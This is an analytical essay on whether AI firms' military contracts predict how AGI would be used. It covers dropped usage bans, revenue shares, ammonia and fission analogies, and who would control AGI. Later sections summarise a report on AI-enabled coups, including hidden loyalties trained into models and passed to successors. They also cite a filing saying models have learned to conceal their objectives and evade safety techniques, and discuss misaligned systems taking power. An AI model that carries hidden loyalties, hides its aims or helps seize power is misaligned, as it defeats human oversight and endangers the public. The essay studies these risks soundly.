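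An event that is unlikely under both hypotheses can still be strong evidence if it is much more likely under one than the other. A company's choices tend to be stronger evidence of its priorities when they lose it money. Giving up civilian customers to serve an army would reveal a lot, while signing a lucrative contract reveals little. Anthropic lost money by refusing to drop its red lines, which is some evidence that at least one developer will accept losses to keep a limit. The refusal is weaker evidence about how AGI would be used, because the Pentagon found other suppliers within months.

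### Two bans that disappeared

The best evidence for the critics' inference is that companies have dropped limits they once set themselves.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The company rewrote the page that day without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI first said it wanted the policy to be clearer, and later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

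Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, pointed out at the time that replacing a ban on "military and warfare" with one on "weapons" left room to support military operations without building a weapon. She was right about where this would lead. OpenAI later made a deal with Anduril, the weapons maker, and won a Pentagon contract, according to the AI Now Institute. A little over two years after removing the ban on military use, it agreed to supply models for classified work.

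Google's ban was more specific, and the company had publicized it more. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2018 that Google's AI principles were "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They included a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Another part ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed both on 4 February 2025. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in AI.

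Both explanations have some merit, since a ban on all military use would stop a company from helping to defend a hospital network against military hackers, and a principle written in 2018 could not have anticipated chatbots. But both companies could have kept a narrower ban on choosing targets, and neither did. They would also face much more pressure to serve armed forces if they had AGI, because it would be worth far more to an army than today's models. A developer's promise not to allow some use of AGI therefore deserves little trust unless something other than the developer enforces it.

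Companies' dropped promises change the forecast more than the contracts do. If the chance of seeing companies drop them were 0.8 in the harmful case and 0.55 in the beneficial one, the probability of the harmful case would rise from 50% to 59%. The 0.55 has to be fairly high because companies also drop promises in cases that turn out well.

The military's stated aims also matter. Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 that embracing AI would make the armed forces "more lethal". When asked about the classified deal that April, a Google spokesperson instead mentioned logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. Both statements can be accurate, because Google was listing some of the uses and Hegseth was describing the military's purpose.

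### What most people use the models for

The first evidence against the inference is how ordinary people use AI. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI and outside economists in September 2025, analyzed about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and most messages were unrelated to paid work. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, found that same month that coding accounted for about 36% of conversations in the Claude app, education for 12% and science for 7%.

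Both studies are more than a year old, and neither could include data from classified networks. OpenAI's also left out business accounts. They therefore don't measure military use, but they show how much other use there is. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI's study appeared. The half a million Pentagon staff who use generative AI nearly every day would be 0.07% of that number, even if they all used ChatGPT.

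Revenue is a better guide to what a company depends on. The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue can be estimated from the company's court and IPO filings. In March 2026 its head of public sector business told a court that the blacklisting would cost it more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million a year from the whole public sector. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the company's total revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $44.3 billion a year.

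OpenAI has published no comparable filing. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. The company's Pentagon contract from that year is worth at most $200 million.

| | Government revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon only | $150 million a year, forecast | $44.3 billion a year | 0.3% |
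| Anthropic, whole public sector | $500 million a year, forecast | $44.3 billion a year | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 Pentagon contract | at most $200 million | $13.07 billion | at most 1.5% |

The Anthropic forecasts predate most of the year's growth. Revenue in the first quarter was $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Over a full year at that rate, the Pentagon's share would have been 0.8% and the public sector's 2.6%. Anthropic's finance chief also told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of Pentagon work were at risk in 2026, which suggests that $150 million is low. Anthropic probably received less government revenue than any of these forecasts, because the government was cutting ties with the company.

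OpenAI's row leaves out its 2026 classified agreement, whose value is not public, but its revenue has grown too. Axios reports an annual rate of $40 billion by August 2026, and $200 million would be 0.5% of that. For Google, a $200 million contract is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars its parent company takes in each year, although Google also sells the Pentagon cloud computing. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an exception because it was a large defence contractor long before it sold a language model.

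Sales to governments could grow quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue from public sector customers rose fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected several billion dollars of such business within five years. But even $5 billion a year would be 7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

These figures are good evidence that most developers could survive losing their military customers. They also suggest that developers will keep building models mainly for offices, programmers and laboratories. But they can't be used to estimate how many people will die, because a list of 1,000 targets costs no more to generate than a long business report.

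### Fertiliser, explosives and the bomb

Ammonia synthesis is a useful historical test because ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air could combine with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened in 1913 to make fertiliser. A year later Germany was at war, and the British blockade cut it off from Chilean saltpetre, its main source of nitrates for explosives, so BASF began converting ammonia into nitrates for shells.

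Someone who applied the third premise to the German ammonia industry in 1916 would have wrongly predicted that ammonia synthesis would mainly serve war. In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008), Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that fertiliser made with this process was feeding about 48% of the world's population, or about 3.2 billion people. Vaclav Smil, who wrote a history of the process, had put the share at about 40% around 2000.

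Erisman and colleagues also linked explosives made with the process to 100 to 150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century. That estimate is much less reliable. It is close to the total death toll of those wars, but many people died of hunger, disease or massacre, and armies with saltpetre would have killed many of the others anyway. The food estimate has a similar problem. Without the fertiliser, farmers would have ploughed more land, people would have eaten less meat, and many of the 3.2 billion would never have been born. Feeding people is also different from saving them from death. Still, if both true figures were half as large, the fertiliser would have fed at least 20 people for each person the explosives killed.

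Ammonia therefore counts against the critics' inference, but it also makes the military's small share of revenue less reassuring. Farmers have long used most of the world's ammonia, yet the small share used for explosives may have killed tens of millions of people.

Nuclear fission, by contrast, was used in weapons before it supplied public electricity. German scientists discovered it in December 1938, and its first large-scale use was the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. No reactor supplied a public electricity grid until 1954. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing coal and gas. By that estimate, fission has saved many more people than it has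 killed. But a nuclear war could reverse that balance within a day, while no comparable event could undo the benefits of a century of harvests.

Much of the difference comes from who wanted each technology and who controlled it. Millions of farmers gained from fertiliser, any firm with the equipment could sell it, and nobody had a better way to feed that many people. Governments had no substitute for the bomb, but nuclear power had to compete with cheap coal. The bomb also needed rare materials and enormous factories, which governments built in secret during a war, and a handful of leaders still decide whether to use it.

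AGI would resemble fertiliser in having a vast number of civilian buyers, and its use in medicine alone could bring enormous benefits. But it would also come from a few very expensive facilities that governments want to control, as the bomb did, and its worst uses could kill millions at once. Which of these features matter more will depend largely on who decides how AGI is used.

### Who would decide?

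**Companies** would decide first, and few people control them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust elects most of the directors, and Anthropic must balance profit against the public benefit named in its charter, "the long-term benefit of humanity". This leaves Anthropic's leaders freer than most executives to turn down money, but outsiders who dislike the company's choices can do little about them. Google's founders also hold most of the votes at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

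**Governments** can overrule all of these people. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Fortune (2026). That order stopped a company from supplying a product, which is easier than forcing it to supply one. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude but never did. A government would have much more reason to try with AGI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

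If governments can take control of AI models whenever they care enough, a company's current contracts are poor evidence of how AGI would be used. The military could take over a decisive model within weeks of its creation, even if the developer had no military customers. How the government behaves, including whether it obeys its own laws, would then matter more than what any chief executive intends.

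Voters can replace a government, but they act slowly and cannot judge a secret programme. The people most likely to be attacked, such as those in Iran or Somalia, have no vote in the country attacking them, so voters are probably better at protecting themselves from their own government's AI than at protecting foreigners.

The systems themselves could refuse. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

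Such a refusal would still work on a classified network, but the constitution covers Claude models for general use, so a version for an armed force may follow different rules. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when it objects to what its developer is doing. Anthropic sensibly included this rule because a model with mistaken values would be much more dangerous if it resisted correction. But the rule also means that anyone who controls the model and has the skill to retrain it can remove the refusal. The refusal therefore protects better against a customer who only uses the model than against a government or an executive who has taken possession of it.

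### Work that once needed many people's consent

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators depend on soldiers who will shoot, officials who will process orders, and workers who will turn up the next day.

Fertiliser and fission did not change this. AGI could, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It describes three ways in which a small group, or one person, could seize power even in an established democracy:

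- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model. That model could then help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on, until it reached military systems that had passed every test.
- A few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack an army's robots.

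In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is threatening it. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders. Anyone plotting a coup would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the other units stayed out of the way.

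All of this needs AI far beyond today's, and the first route also needs robots that can replace soldiers. Other people would have AI too, and Forethought accepts that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead. It thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels, but it gives no overall probability. The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence does not show how likely it is.

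The terms of current military contracts are better evidence of how AGI would be used than the fact that the contracts exist. A contract that allows all lawful uses does not permit a coup, because a coup is illegal, but the government using the model also interprets the law. The Intercept points to the Trump administration's attacks on boats it accuses of smuggling drugs, which had killed more than 180 people by the spring of 2026. Many lawyers consider the attacks illegal, but the administration relies on a secret memo in which the Justice Department calls them lawful. A model trained to follow the government's interpretation of the law would have no reason to refuse to help with such attacks.

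Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon has moved toward using several suppliers since it stopped depending on Claude, although it did so to secure its supply. Forethought also wants government contracts to include rules against helping with coups, which is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon telling its suppliers to drop their own restrictions.

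Mass killing has usually required thousands of participants, some of whom have hesitated, leaked plans or helped people escape. With a loyal AI workforce, a ruler could act without anyone's consent, and nobody could remove that ruler by going on strike. The ruler might still choose to kill nobody, and might even spread medicines widely, but the outcome could depend on one person's wishes. Early commercial use would be least informative in this case, because people could use a model for years to write software and tutor children before a small group used its successor for something else.

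### A system that serves nobody's purposes

All these possibilities assume that someone decides what AGI does. If a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, were capable enough, the danger would come from its own aims rather than from what people used it for. Forethought notes that plotters might use AI that only seemed loyal to stage a successful coup, and then lose power to the AI.

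Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The company also said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan also reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Deaths of this kind do not fit any of the three channels (attacks, large wars and civilian benefits), so they need to be counted separately, by multiplying the probability of such a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 82 million expected deaths, more than the world's deaths from all causes in a year. At Amodei's lower figure of 10%, it would be 820 million. His range is a personal judgement, but even a much smaller probability could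 mean more expected deaths than all airstrikes so far have caused.

Military contracts reveal little about that probability, because a system could also become misaligned in civilian work such as hospital paperwork. Military use could still raise it. An armed force that fears a rival may deploy a model before testing it properly, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to spot warning signs. If the model controls weapons, a failure that would produce a faulty spreadsheet in an office could kill people before anyone can switch the model off.
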